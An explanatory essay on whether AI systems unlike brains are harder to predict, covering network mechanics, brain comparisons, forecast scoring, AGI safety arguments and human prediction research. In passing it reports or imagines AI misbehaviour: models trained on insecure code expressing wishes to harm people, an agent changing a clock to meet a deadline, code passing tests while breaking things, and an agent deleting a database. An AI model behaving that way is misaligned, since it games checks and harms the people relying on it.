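# Does engineering away from biological mechanisms make AI behavior harder to predict?

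## What counts as departing from biology, and what counts as predicting behavior?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Chatbots, image recognizers and coding agents all run on them. The name and the earliest designs came from the nervous system. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a switch that is either on or off, and argued that a net of such switches could carry out simple logic. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls their scheme "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous systems. Since 1943, engineers have kept the parts of the idea that worked and added many that are not based on brains.

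Deciding when to rely on an AI system requires guessing what it will do, and people get most of their practice at such guesses from other people. Some researchers conclude that this practice is of little use with machines that compute and learn as no brain does. Others reply that a copied brain would be harder to predict than a designed machine, since the machine at least comes with a design. Both "unlike a brain" and "predictable" have several meanings, and much of the disagreement depends on which ones a speaker has in mind.

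### How an artificial network computes and learns

A network consists of layers of units, each holding one number, its activity. Each unit after the first layer multiplies the activity of each unit in the previous layer by a weight (a number for the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights store what the network has learned. For example, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph might set the activities in the first layer, and the last layer might give one score for "cat" and another for "dog".

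*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) describes backpropagation, the standard way of setting those weights. The algorithm first compares the network's output with the right answer and gives each output unit an error term, which is positive if the unit's activity was too low and negative if it was too high. It then works backward through the layers, calculating each unit's error term by adding up the error terms of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection, and adjusting for the slope of the fixed function. Finally, every weight changes in proportion to the sending unit's activity times the receiving unit's error term. If the activity is 0.5, the error term 0.2 and the step size 0.1, the weight rises by 0.01. Training repeats these steps over a very large number of examples.

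Most language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The transformer's central operation, attention, computes how relevant each token is to every other token and mixes their information accordingly. In "the key would not turn because it was bent", attention lets the numbers for "it" take in information from "key". The network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

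Training starts with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens for the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Developers then fine-tune the network on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, a person or program scores it, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This last stage has become more important. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which describes models for long tasks such as writing software, attributes most of their practical ability to training after the first 29.2 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning can move a model away from the human writing it learned to imitate in pre-training, because it favors whatever scores well, whether or not a person would do it that way.

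### How brains differ

A biological neuron is a living cell that sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which make it release chemicals onto the next cells. The rate and pattern of the spikes can carry information. Quanta Magazine reports that one maggot neuron has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and fires faster the further the body stretches. An artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. It also uses slower chemicals, called neuromodulators, which spread across whole brain regions and change how those regions work over seconds to minutes. A standard artificial network has no obvious equivalent.

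Signals in the brain loop back on themselves, so its state at one moment shapes the next even when nothing new comes in. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that a transformer has no such loops. It works in separate steps, doesn't track the passage of time, and needs no working memory because the program feeds the lengthening text back in at every step. Attention shares little with the psychological faculty except the name, and it multiplies one set of activities by another, which is awkward for neurons to do. Some newer models bring back a form of recurrence, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, which combines attention with Mamba, a component that carries a running state along the text. But the essay counts Mamba among the designs that need not have any parallel in neuroscience, so adding recurrence doesn't necessarily make a model more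 like the brain.

Learning rules are the oldest point of contrast. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, can react only to what is present there. The best-known local rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a connection according to which of its two neurons fired first and how long before the other. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) notes that this rule alone cannot teach a network to reach a goal, and describes "three-factor" rules that add a reward signal broadcast to every synapse. In backpropagation, by contrast, each weight change depends on everything downstream of that weight, and the error travels back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. It also needs a separate backward pass, while brain circuits run continuously.

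We don't yet know how wide this gap is. Whittington and Bogacz review simulations in which errors sent back through random connections still train a network to classify well, which weakens the objection about matching weights. They also describe networks with dedicated error units that come close to backpropagation's weight changes using only local information. In 2026, MIT described an experiment by Mark Harnett's team that linked eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a display and a sugar reward. The mouse succeeded only when some of those neurons became more active and others less. As the mice learned, the two groups received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input. When the team suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn. Cortex therefore seems to have one ingredient of backpropagation, a correction specific to each neuron, but it is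 still unknown whether cortex computes that correction in a similar way.

Language models also learn from far more language than children do. Children hear between two and seven million words a year and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training text is more than a hundred thousand times as large. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* stresses that children also learn with a body, among people who respond to them. Yet using this much data is partly a choice. The BabyLM Challenge limited contestants to 100 million words of text, and the best entries did better on its tests than Llama 2, which had trained on trillions. Children also don't start from nothing, since *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*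 (2025) counts evolution as the brain's pre-training.

These differences can occur separately. For example, an engineer can build a network from brain-like spiking units and train it by backpropagation, a learning rule that brains may not use.

### Likeness of mechanism, of representation and of behavior

A system has a brain-like mechanism if its parts or learning rules follow those of nervous systems. A representation is the pattern of activity, written as a list of numbers, with which a system responds to an input. A system's representations are brain-like if they relate items to one another much as brain activity does, regardless of what produced them. Researchers have several ways of scoring how similar two sets of representations are. A system's behavior is human-like if its outputs match those of people on the same inputs, including their mistakes.

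Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, treat matching the brain's internal representations and matching its behavior as separate goals. Part of their reasoning is that behavior can be written as *g(f(x))*, where *x* is the input and *f(x)* is the internal representation. Two systems that behave differently must differ in *f* or *g*, but two that behave alike may differ too, because different pairs of *f* and *g* can give the same result. For example, one pupil may work out three times seven by adding while another recalls it from a table. Both answer 21, but the pupil with the table may be stuck on three times seventeen. A match on familiar questions is therefore weak ground for predicting the answer to an unfamiliar one.

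Similar representations can likewise mislead. Language models that have only processed written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* attributes this to word length. The model's activity encodes the number of letters in a word, the auditory cortex tracks the sounds, and words with more letters tend to have more sounds. When the researchers removed the information about word length from the model, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Feather and colleagues observe that spiking networks, despite their brain-like mechanism, often do worse than ordinary ones at predicting neural responses or behavior.

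The distinction matters most for language models. Their mechanism is very different from a brain's, but they are trained on human writing, and to predict what a person will write next, a model has to capture a good deal about people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering a question about why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors", and why another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

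The persona account also offers an explanation for why models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. It holds that the training made it more likely that the Assistant is a character who sabotages code, and that such a character has other bad traits. The wider effect disappeared when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, as one would expect if writing such code on request isn't a sign of bad character. If the account is right, ordinary intuition about people can help somewhat in predicting the behavior of a system with nothing like a human brain. But the account largely explains results that had already surprised researchers, which is an easier test than predicting new ones, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior it covers.

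### What there is to predict, and who does the predicting

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out AI predictability as a research field, focuses on predicting measurable outcomes such as success or safety, because predicting an AI system rarely means predicting its exact output. Someone who orders an original speech, for example, wants sentences they could not have foreseen, but would still like to know in advance that none will be offensive.

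Even so, predicting behavior can mean predicting several different things. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The programmer may want to know whether the fix will work or, if it fails, what kind of failure to expect, such as an honest report of failure or code that passes the tests but breaks something else. A supervisor watching the agent needs to anticipate its next action. The company's security officer worries about rare events, such as the one job in ten thousand in which the agent deletes a customer database. Being able to predict one of these does not mean being able to predict the others. For example, the output of a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly predictable, but predicting its errors requires knowing which pictures show cats, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve. Predictability also doesn't make a system good, since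 a system that always fails is fully predictable.

Predictions of an AI system's behavior can come from a person's intuition, the system's own reports of its confidence, a statistical model fitted to past results, or an account of the system's mechanism. One example of a statistical model is an assessor, a separate model trained to predict whether an AI system will succeed on a given task. An account of the mechanism lets people work out what the system will do in cases unlike any tested before.

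How predictable a system is depends on which of these one has. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One gets worse as the road gets more winding, and anyone who knows this can forecast its trips well. The performance of others depends on both bends and fog. For the last two, no simple rule based on bends and fog works. The paper formally defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor from a given class can reach on a given budget. So an AI system might be hard for its users to predict but easy for a statistical model with enough test results.

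An account of the mechanism should be more useful because it should hold out-of-distribution, on inputs unlike those in training or testing. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to infer the forces behind the motion, the implied law of gravity changed with the subset of data they examined. Such a model can predict familiar orbits very well and still be useless for planning a flight to the moon. Good accounts of mechanism are scarce for AI systems too, even though their makers have access to every weight. Engineers design the training procedure, which then produces the weights, so they can know the design without understanding the resulting system.

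### How to score a prediction

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts that give each task a probability of success. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between these outcomes and the stated probabilities, so lower is better. If six of ten tasks succeed, a forecaster who said 90% every time gets six squares of 0.01 and four of 0.81, which average 0.33. A forecaster who said 60% every time gets 0.24.

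The 60% forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, but it cannot tell which tasks are more likely to succeed. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means no ability to separate successes from failures, and 1 means perfect separation.

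| Forecast for the ten tasks | Brier score | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.33 | No | 0.50 |
| 60% for all | 0.24 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 80% for five tasks (four succeed), 40% for the other five (two succeed) | 0.20 | Yes | 0.71 |
| 95% for the six that succeed, 90% for the four that fail | 0.33 | No | 1.00 |

The forecaster in the bottom row sorts the tasks perfectly but scores as badly as the one in the top row, because its probabilities for the failures are far too high. Sorting is enough for choosing the safer of two jobs for an AI system, but deciding whether either job is safe enough to hand over requires accurate probabilities.

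Chance also limits how accurate a forecast can be. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If it succeeds 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 70%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. With rare events, an uninformative forecast can still score well. If an agent deletes a database once in ten thousand jobs, a forecaster who always says "never" gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001 but gives no warning of the deletion.

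## Why might a brain-like system be easier to predict, and why might it be harder?

Some people expect a brain-like system to be easier to predict because they can draw on their familiarity with human minds. Others expect it to be harder because they rely on analysis, which works best on machines whose designers chose each part for a known reason.

### Using one's own mind as a model

The argument from familiarity goes roughly like this:

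1. People predict one another largely by using their own minds as a model.
2. This works because a given belief or goal leads to much the same thoughts and actions in both minds.
3. In a system that works very differently inside, the same belief or goal may lead somewhere else.
4. So the usual method fails on such a system, and people need another one.

If a colleague wants to finish a report by midnight, you can guess that she will skip dinner and cut the appendix, because that is what you would do. An AI agent with the same stated goal might meet the deadline by changing the computer's clock. How accurately people can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place is an empirical question, but the argument depends only on this method working better on people than on anything else.

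Without that method, people can still generalize from what they see a system do. This works while the system keeps doing the same kind of thing, but tends to fail when someone puts it to a new use. Nobody has a complete account of the mechanism to use instead, even for the human mind, which people can also observe from the inside. Some tasks partly solve this problem by constraining behavior whatever happens inside the system. For example, a valid proof has to obey the rules of logic no matter what wrote it.

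Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, apply the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. They think reasoning from human behavior is appropriate for neuromorphic AGI, which imitates the essential computations of human cognition, but not for other kinds. They recommend giving such a system basic social drives, such as affiliation and caregiving, and rewards that fade once it has had enough, as the reward of eating does after a meal. People know from experience how such drives tend to affect behavior. But one of the paper's authors has since decided that this isn't enough. Human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, and people behave well partly because of the society around them, which an AI system would not share. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*,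 Steven Byrnes, who works on finding the brain circuits behind those instincts, also describes using a brain-like algorithm safely as an open problem.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, propose the brain as a template for safe AI. They argue that evolution built strong constraints into the brain that let people learn from society and take part in it, and that engineers who understood those constraints might be able to transfer them to machines. The result would be a kind of intelligence "which we have experience dealing with". They add that a detailed simulation of a whole human brain might fail in more human-like ways, and that people could reason about it with the intuitions they use for each other. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter by one of the team, describes a failure that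 people would not expect from those intuitions. An image classifier confidently labeled a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after someone added noise too faint for people to see.

People wage war, hold prejudices and fall for manipulation, so a familiar mind could still be dangerous. Mineault and colleagues accept this, and add that identical twins can lead very different lives, so even a good copy may not do what the original would have done. They therefore propose copying selectively, keeping traits such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds. But The Transmitter concedes that neuroscientists poorly understand many of the relevant functions, including how people balance competing rewards. Selective copying also gives up some of the familiarity. If a system had human perception but not human fears or loyalties, people could not guess its behavior by consulting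 their own minds.

Even a complete copy of a brain could end up in situations that no person has been in, because software can run faster than a brain and its owner can duplicate it. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that copied minds might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people do. At that speed, a copy would do about a year's thinking in a working day. Nobody has experience with a person who thinks that fast, or with thousands of copies of the same person.

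If familiarity matters as much as the argument requires, people without technical training should predict brain-like systems better than other systems that perform equally well. The advantage should be largest in new situations, where people have no record of past behavior to rely on.

### Expecting human answers from a non-human process

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people keep using the familiar method where it doesn't apply. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, to build AI whose only goal is to find simple explanations for what it observes. He expected such an AI to find people interesting and protect them, because they produce science and art, which reward that search.

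Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI could do far better without people. It could build huge numbers of devices that each turn a short number, called a seed, into complicated-looking data, and then reveal the seeds. Each revealed seed would be a simple explanation of a complicated observation. A person would find this pointless, but the goal doesn't rule it out. They guess that Schmidhuber considered only options a human lover of simplicity would like.

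Their other example is an experiment from the late 1970s, in which Michael Wade and colleagues selected groups of beetles for slower population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some cannibalized larvae. None ate less and left food for others, as one might have hoped.

The beetle example does not really support a contrast between brains and machines, because the beetles had ordinary insect nervous systems throughout. The outcome was hard to guess because selection favored slow growth, however the beetles achieved it. Reinforcement learning also favors whatever scores well, and it would do so in a network of realistic neurons too. The argument therefore implies that systems will surprise us by meeting their stated objective in ways nobody thought to forbid, and that this should become more common as they get better at searching for solutions,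 whether or not their mechanisms are brain-like.

To predict what a very capable system will do, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend asking how one could get as much of its goal as possible if nothing else mattered. The system may find a better plan, so the answer won't show what it will do, but it can rule out plans that achieve much less. This advice assumes that the system has a goal and pursues nothing else. Eric Drexler objects to what he calls "unconditional anthropomorphism", the assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solver must resemble an animal. AI systems, unlike animals, don't descend from ancestors that had to survive to reproduce. Drexler adds that the rational agent of economic theory is itself an idealized human. If he is right, expecting an AI to single-mindedly maximize a goal may also project human traits onto it.

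### Why Bostrom ranked loose copies last

The best-known argument against borrowing from the brain comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eth describes the three routes to AGI that it compares. In de novo AI, programmers devise the algorithms themselves. In neuromorphic AI, they copy some key features of the brain's architecture. In whole brain emulation, they scan one particular person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. Bostrom's argument is roughly:

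1. Engineers can copy a part of the brain that works without knowing why it works, so a system made of such parts is messy and comes with no guarantees.
2. A cleanly designed system could come with guarantees, because its makers can build it in a way they understand.
3. A faithful emulation has no such guarantees, but it inherits human values, such as compassion, from the person whose brain it copies.
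4. A loose copy has neither advantage, so neuromorphic AI is the least safe of the three.

Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the brain. Safety falls at first as systems become messier, then climbs steeply near a complete copy. Safety is different from predictability, since a faithful emulation of a cruel person might be unsafe but quite predictable. But the messiness in the first premise does concern predictability, and there Bostrom and the defenders of familiarity disagree directly, because Bostrom thinks a partial likeness to people is worse than none.

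Bostrom accepts part of the familiarity argument. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, he grants that people have a better idea of how emulations would perform. But he adds that they would know much less about modified emulations, and that engineers can design other AI to be understandable. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he also expects that research would produce a cruder version before a faithful emulation, yielding a "distorted human-ish mind". Even before that, he thinks, the work would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI.

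A faithful human emulation is still a long way off. Mineault and colleagues estimated in 2024 that mapping a human brain's connections with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion, although newer optical methods might bring this below $1 billion. A map alone also leaves out much that affects behavior, such as connection strengths and the rules by which they change. Still, a simulation that connected simplified neurons according to a wiring map of a fruit fly's brain reproduced feeding and grooming behaviors. This suggests that copying the wiring can reproduce some behavior before anyone fully understands it. But biologists had already studied those behaviors well, so they knew what to look for.

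Eth would rather see emulation come first. He argues that brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying mistakes might do little harm, and that psychologists and psychiatrists already have ways of detecting antisocial tendencies. No comparable tests exist for a mind designed from scratch. *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* disputes Bostrom's high ranking of clean designs, arguing that nobody could fully verify any kind of AGI because the real world is too unpredictable and no procedure can check every possible action in advance. If so, a clean design's guarantees would cover only part of its behavior, and its advantage over a loose copy of the brain would be smaller than Bostrom supposed.

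On Bostrom's view, adding a few brain-like features to a network should not make it easier to predict, and may make it harder. Similarity to the brain should start to help only when the copy is nearly complete. Experiments with brain-inspired models can therefore test whether partial similarity makes a network harder to predict, but they can't yet test whether a nearly complete copy would be easier to predict.

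### Aircraft, and what makes a machine analyzable

Aircraft show that a machine can be easier to predict than an animal because it does the same thing in a different way. Mineault and colleagues remark that powered flight did not require copying feathers. They mean that copying nature may be inefficient, but the example also applies to prediction. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust and changes shape with every beat. In an airliner, the engines provide the thrust and a fairly rigid wing provides most of the lift. Engineers can work out before building the plane that, for a given wing, angle and air density, its lift will grow with the square of its airspeed.

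In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, the electronics researcher Adrian Thompson describes the general strategy behind such designs. Engineers break a system into parts they can understand separately and restrict how the parts affect each other. They then treat groups of parts as single units and repeat the process at a larger scale.

This strategy is compatible with ideas from biology. Mineault and colleagues also propose models of cognition with separate modules, such as perception and working memory, and clear interfaces between them so that engineers could check each module on its own. Such a system would still be brain-like in its overall plan.

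Today's neural networks, however, mostly lack the advantage that aircraft have, because nobody assigns each unit a job or limits its effects on the others. They are therefore not the clean designs of Bostrom's second premise, even though they differ greatly from brains. Jilk and colleagues even class DeepMind's deep learning methods as neuromorphic. A network can be hard to predict both by intuition, because it is too unlike a person, and by analysis, because it is too messy.

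### A circuit that nobody designed

Thompson's own experiment, from the 1990s, shows what can happen when a design process doesn't follow the engineers' strategy. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. To find one, he used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modeled on natural selection, on a chip whose components, called cells, can be rewired by software. A string of 1,800 bits specified the connections and functions of 100 cells.

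The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and scored how much its average output differed between the two pitches. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and recombined and mutated versions of the more successful strings filled the other 49 places. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock. Each cell reacts within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Even so, after about 4,100 generations the best circuit told the tones apart without visible error.

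Only 32 of the circuit's 100 cells affected its performance. Several of those had no connected path to the output, yet performance got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range it had been exposed to during the search, but made errors when the chip was heated to 43 °C or cooled to 23.5 °C. When Thompson loaded the same design onto another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%.

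Later analysis explained much of the circuit but not how it measures time. The researchers could detect no activity in it during the high part of each wave, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the wave dropped, the output correctly reflected how long the high part had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a version built from separate chips worked. But the researchers showed that every wave resets the circuit to the same stable state, so they could predict, without understanding the whole device, that it was very unlikely to run normally for months and then suddenly misbehave.

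Natural selection also favors whatever works, however untidy, so brains may well contain similar oddities. An engineer who copies a brain circuit might leave out a side effect that the circuit depends on, just as someone copying Thompson's circuit from its wiring diagram would probably leave out the unconnected cells. This supports Bostrom's first premise. The comparison is limited, though, because Thompson's circuit evolved on one corner of one chip, while brains evolved in bodies that had to cope with changing conditions. Thompson proposed repeating the search on about ten chips at different temperatures, hoping to get a circuit that would work on any chip of that type. An opaque mechanism can still behave reliably if it developed under varied conditions.

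The experiment is a reason to expect unpredictability from today's AI as much as from copied brains, because training a network is also a search for good results with few limits on how the parts interact. If such a search is the main source of unpredictability, any system produced this way should behave well under conditions like its training and fail in odd ways outside them. Its resemblance to a brain would then matter less than how varied its training was and how much of the system people have analyzed.

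### Are language models human-like inside?

Language models are the hardest case for both sides because they are trained on human writing but don't work like brains. The 2023 essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues that a system can predict something well without working the same way. For example, a programmer can work out what a short program will print without tracing each processor instruction. Likewise, a model could predict what people write without thinking as they do.

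The essay also discounts human-looking mistakes as evidence. There are many ways to get something wrong, so two systems of similar ability may give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Some tasks also have no right answer. In one example, a transcript shows a computer storing the number 3 and then displaying 4, and the model has to predict what the computer will display next. A person and a model may make the same guess here only because the question is so odd.

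Jacob Cannell, by contrast, considers language models very human. In a comment on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, he calls the fear of anthropomorphizing AI a blind spot. His reasoning is that a machine that thinks belongs to a class that otherwise contains humans and almost nothing else. He adds that people who expected AI to be human-like were better at predicting the success of deep learning, which he regards as reverse-engineering the brain. The fuller case for this view is:

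1. A network that learns from another network's outputs tends to take on the other's way of working.
2. Language models learn from writing, which is the output of human brains.
3. Brains and artificial networks learn in similar ways, and limits on computing power leave both with few efficient solutions.
4. So language models come to represent and process the world much as people do.

Critics reply that the argument would also apply to a machine with unlimited computing power that predicts text by testing every possible program that could have produced it. Such a machine would learn from the same writing as a language model and predict it superbly, but its workings would be nothing like a person's. Supporters can answer that real networks don't have unlimited power, which is why the third premise mentions efficiency. That premise is about a network's internal workings, so comparing outputs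 cannot establish whether it is true. In the discussion below the 2023 essay, a supporter listed more than a dozen studies comparing language models with brain activity. The essay's author answered that the studies show a likeness to the parts of the brain that process language, not to human thinking as a whole.

Another participant suggested playing a partly predictable sequence to people as sound, feeding it as tokens to a transformer that has had no other training, and comparing the errors each makes. Since the transformer would never have seen human writing, any errors it shared with people could not come from imitation. The author found the idea interesting but doubted that any comparison of errors would be convincing without examining the mechanisms behind them.

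Someone who only wants to forecast a model's behavior can accept weaker evidence than that. Under the persona account described earlier, a model could play a human-like character well enough for intuitions about people to work, whatever its internal mechanism. The forecaster then needs the likeness to hold in situations that the training text does not cover. If Cannell is right, it should, and models should keep making recognizably human mistakes as they improve. If the likeness came only from imitation and similar ability, it should fade on unfamiliar tasks and as models surpass people. Neither result would show that the models are safe, and those who call them very human don't claim that it would, since people often work against each other.

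## How well do people predict other people?

Psychologists have tested how well people predict one another, and the answer depends a great deal on what they ask people to predict.

### Guessing what a partner is thinking

Empathic accuracy is the ability to infer what another person is thinking or feeling at a given moment. William Ickes and colleagues developed the usual test in 1990. Two people talk on camera. One then watches the recording and writes down what they were thinking at certain points, while the other tries to guess those thoughts. Judges compare the guesses with the reports.

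*Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues, 2016) gave a version of this test to 155 couples who had been together for 12 years on average. Each couple spent 11 minutes discussing a problem in their relationship, such as money or trust. The partners then separately watched a video of the discussion, which stopped every 90 seconds. At each stop, they typed what they had been thinking and feeling at that moment and guessed what their partner had been. Judges compared each guess with the partner's own report and gave it two points if the content was essentially the same, one if it was similar and none if it was different.

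Men earned 20% of the possible points for guessing another person's thoughts, and women earned 19%. For feelings, men earned 21% and women 22%. A score of 20% could mean that one guess in five was right, or that two in five were partly right. The best score anyone got for thoughts was 55%.

This test is hard because a thought can be about anything and the partner may have given no sign of it. The couples were also arguing, and Hinnekens and colleagues cite evidence that people guess less accurately when the truth might hurt the relationship. Most importantly, the test measures knowledge of thoughts, not behavior, and a man who doesn't know what his wife is thinking may still know that she is about to leave the room.

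*Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (Schroeder, Husman and Hodges, 2025), a review of this research, reports that friends guess better than strangers and that accuracy generally rises as observers see more of a person. The study of couples shows that people can live together for years and still miss most of each other's thoughts, but it had no strangers for comparison, so it can't show how much those 12 years helped.

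### Predicting what a peer will choose

Choices are closer to what people usually want to predict. *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which people predicted how a particular peer would respond to various situations. Every question had two possible answers. A question might be, for example, whether a student would lend her notes to a classmate who had skipped the lecture. The predictors also stated how likely they were to be right. A prediction was right if it matched the peer's own response.

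Some students made predictions about a person they had just met and interviewed, and others about their roommate. Both groups consistently overestimated their accuracy, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Knowing someone may improve predictions, but it did not keep students from being overconfident in them.

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points across more than 10,000 judgments in this and a related set of studies. With a gap that size, someone who feels 80% sure is right 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

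Those judgments included people's predictions about their own future behavior. This weakens the case that people predict well by using their own minds as models, since nobody has a closer model of a person than that person. Prediction may be difficult partly because behavior depends on details of the situation that the predictor doesn't know in advance, which would affect predictions about any kind of mind.

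### Why everyday prediction works better

People predict each other well enough to run airlines and meet for lunch, which they couldn't do if their everyday predictions were as inaccurate as the ones in these studies. One reason for the difference is that psychologists choose questions with uncertain answers, rather than predictable ones such as whether a bus driver will follow the route.

The bus driver's behavior is easy to predict because the job largely determines it. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant, where customers know to order from the server and not from another diner, without knowing anything about the server as an individual. Norms and incentives also make strangers easier to predict. A cashier will probably hand over the right change, and the customer can expect this without knowing whether the reason is honesty,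 habit or fear of being fired.

Knowledge about a group can help people guess its members' private thoughts. Hodges and Kezer describe an earlier study in which people guessed the thoughts of new mothers. Those who relied more on stereotypes, such as lack of sleep and love for the baby, guessed better because the stereotypes were largely true. When 326 White American students guessed the thoughts of Middle Eastern men in filmed interviews, those who made more stereotypical guesses were also more accurate. Hodges and Kezer had expected the opposite, but perhaps the students' stereotypes were less negative than they had assumed.

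Words help more than body language. In one experiment that Hodges and Kezer review, people who only heard a speaker guessed about as well as people who also saw the video, while people who saw the video with the words made unintelligible did clearly worse. In another, even a bare transcript was more useful than video alone.

People can also ask others what they think or plan to do. Schroeder and colleagues point out that good teachers have students explain their thinking instead of trying to guess it. Asking can also make behavior more predictable. A friend who says she will come on Tuesday gives herself a reason to come, because not coming would break her word.

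Much of this doesn't require the predictor's mind to resemble the other person's. A visitor from another planet could learn that servers bring food, for example. A defender of the familiarity argument can reply that people learn such rules quickly, and understand each other's words, because they already have so much in common. These studies don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### A model that predicts people without working like them

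If predicting people required a similar mind, statistical models should do badly at it. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, to predict choices in psychology experiments.

Binz and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and wrote out 160 experiments as text. A typical passage describes a choice between two slot machines, then lists which button the participant pressed each time and how many points it won or lost. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of people's responses, not on the rest of the text. The resulting model, Centaur, is an ordinary transformer, and nobody designed any part of it to imitate a brain.

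To test it, they held back 10% of the participants from training. They measured its accuracy by negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, averaged over all choices. Lower scores are better. Giving each of two options a 50% probability scores 0.69.

Centaur scored 0.44 (lower is better), against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for each task. In terms of probability, Centaur typically assigned 64% to the choice a person made, and the psychologists' models assigned 57%. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did better when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option game.

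The lead over specialized models is clear, but 64% is still far from certainty, probably in part because people's choices are somewhat random.

Critics have mostly questioned how Centaur gets its results. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu) found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in a person's earlier choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested it on the four tasks where it does best. With the instructions removed, or replaced with an order always to answer J, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. With everything removed except the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two.

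Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. That matters for a theory of the mind, but less for forecasting. The text in the misleading condition still included people's earlier choices, which clearly did not follow the order to answer J, so a good forecaster should have ignored that order. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes that the critique doesn't refute Centaur's success with new participants. But this success doesn't rule out that Centaur used a shortcut, since new participants may well have the same habits as the old ones.

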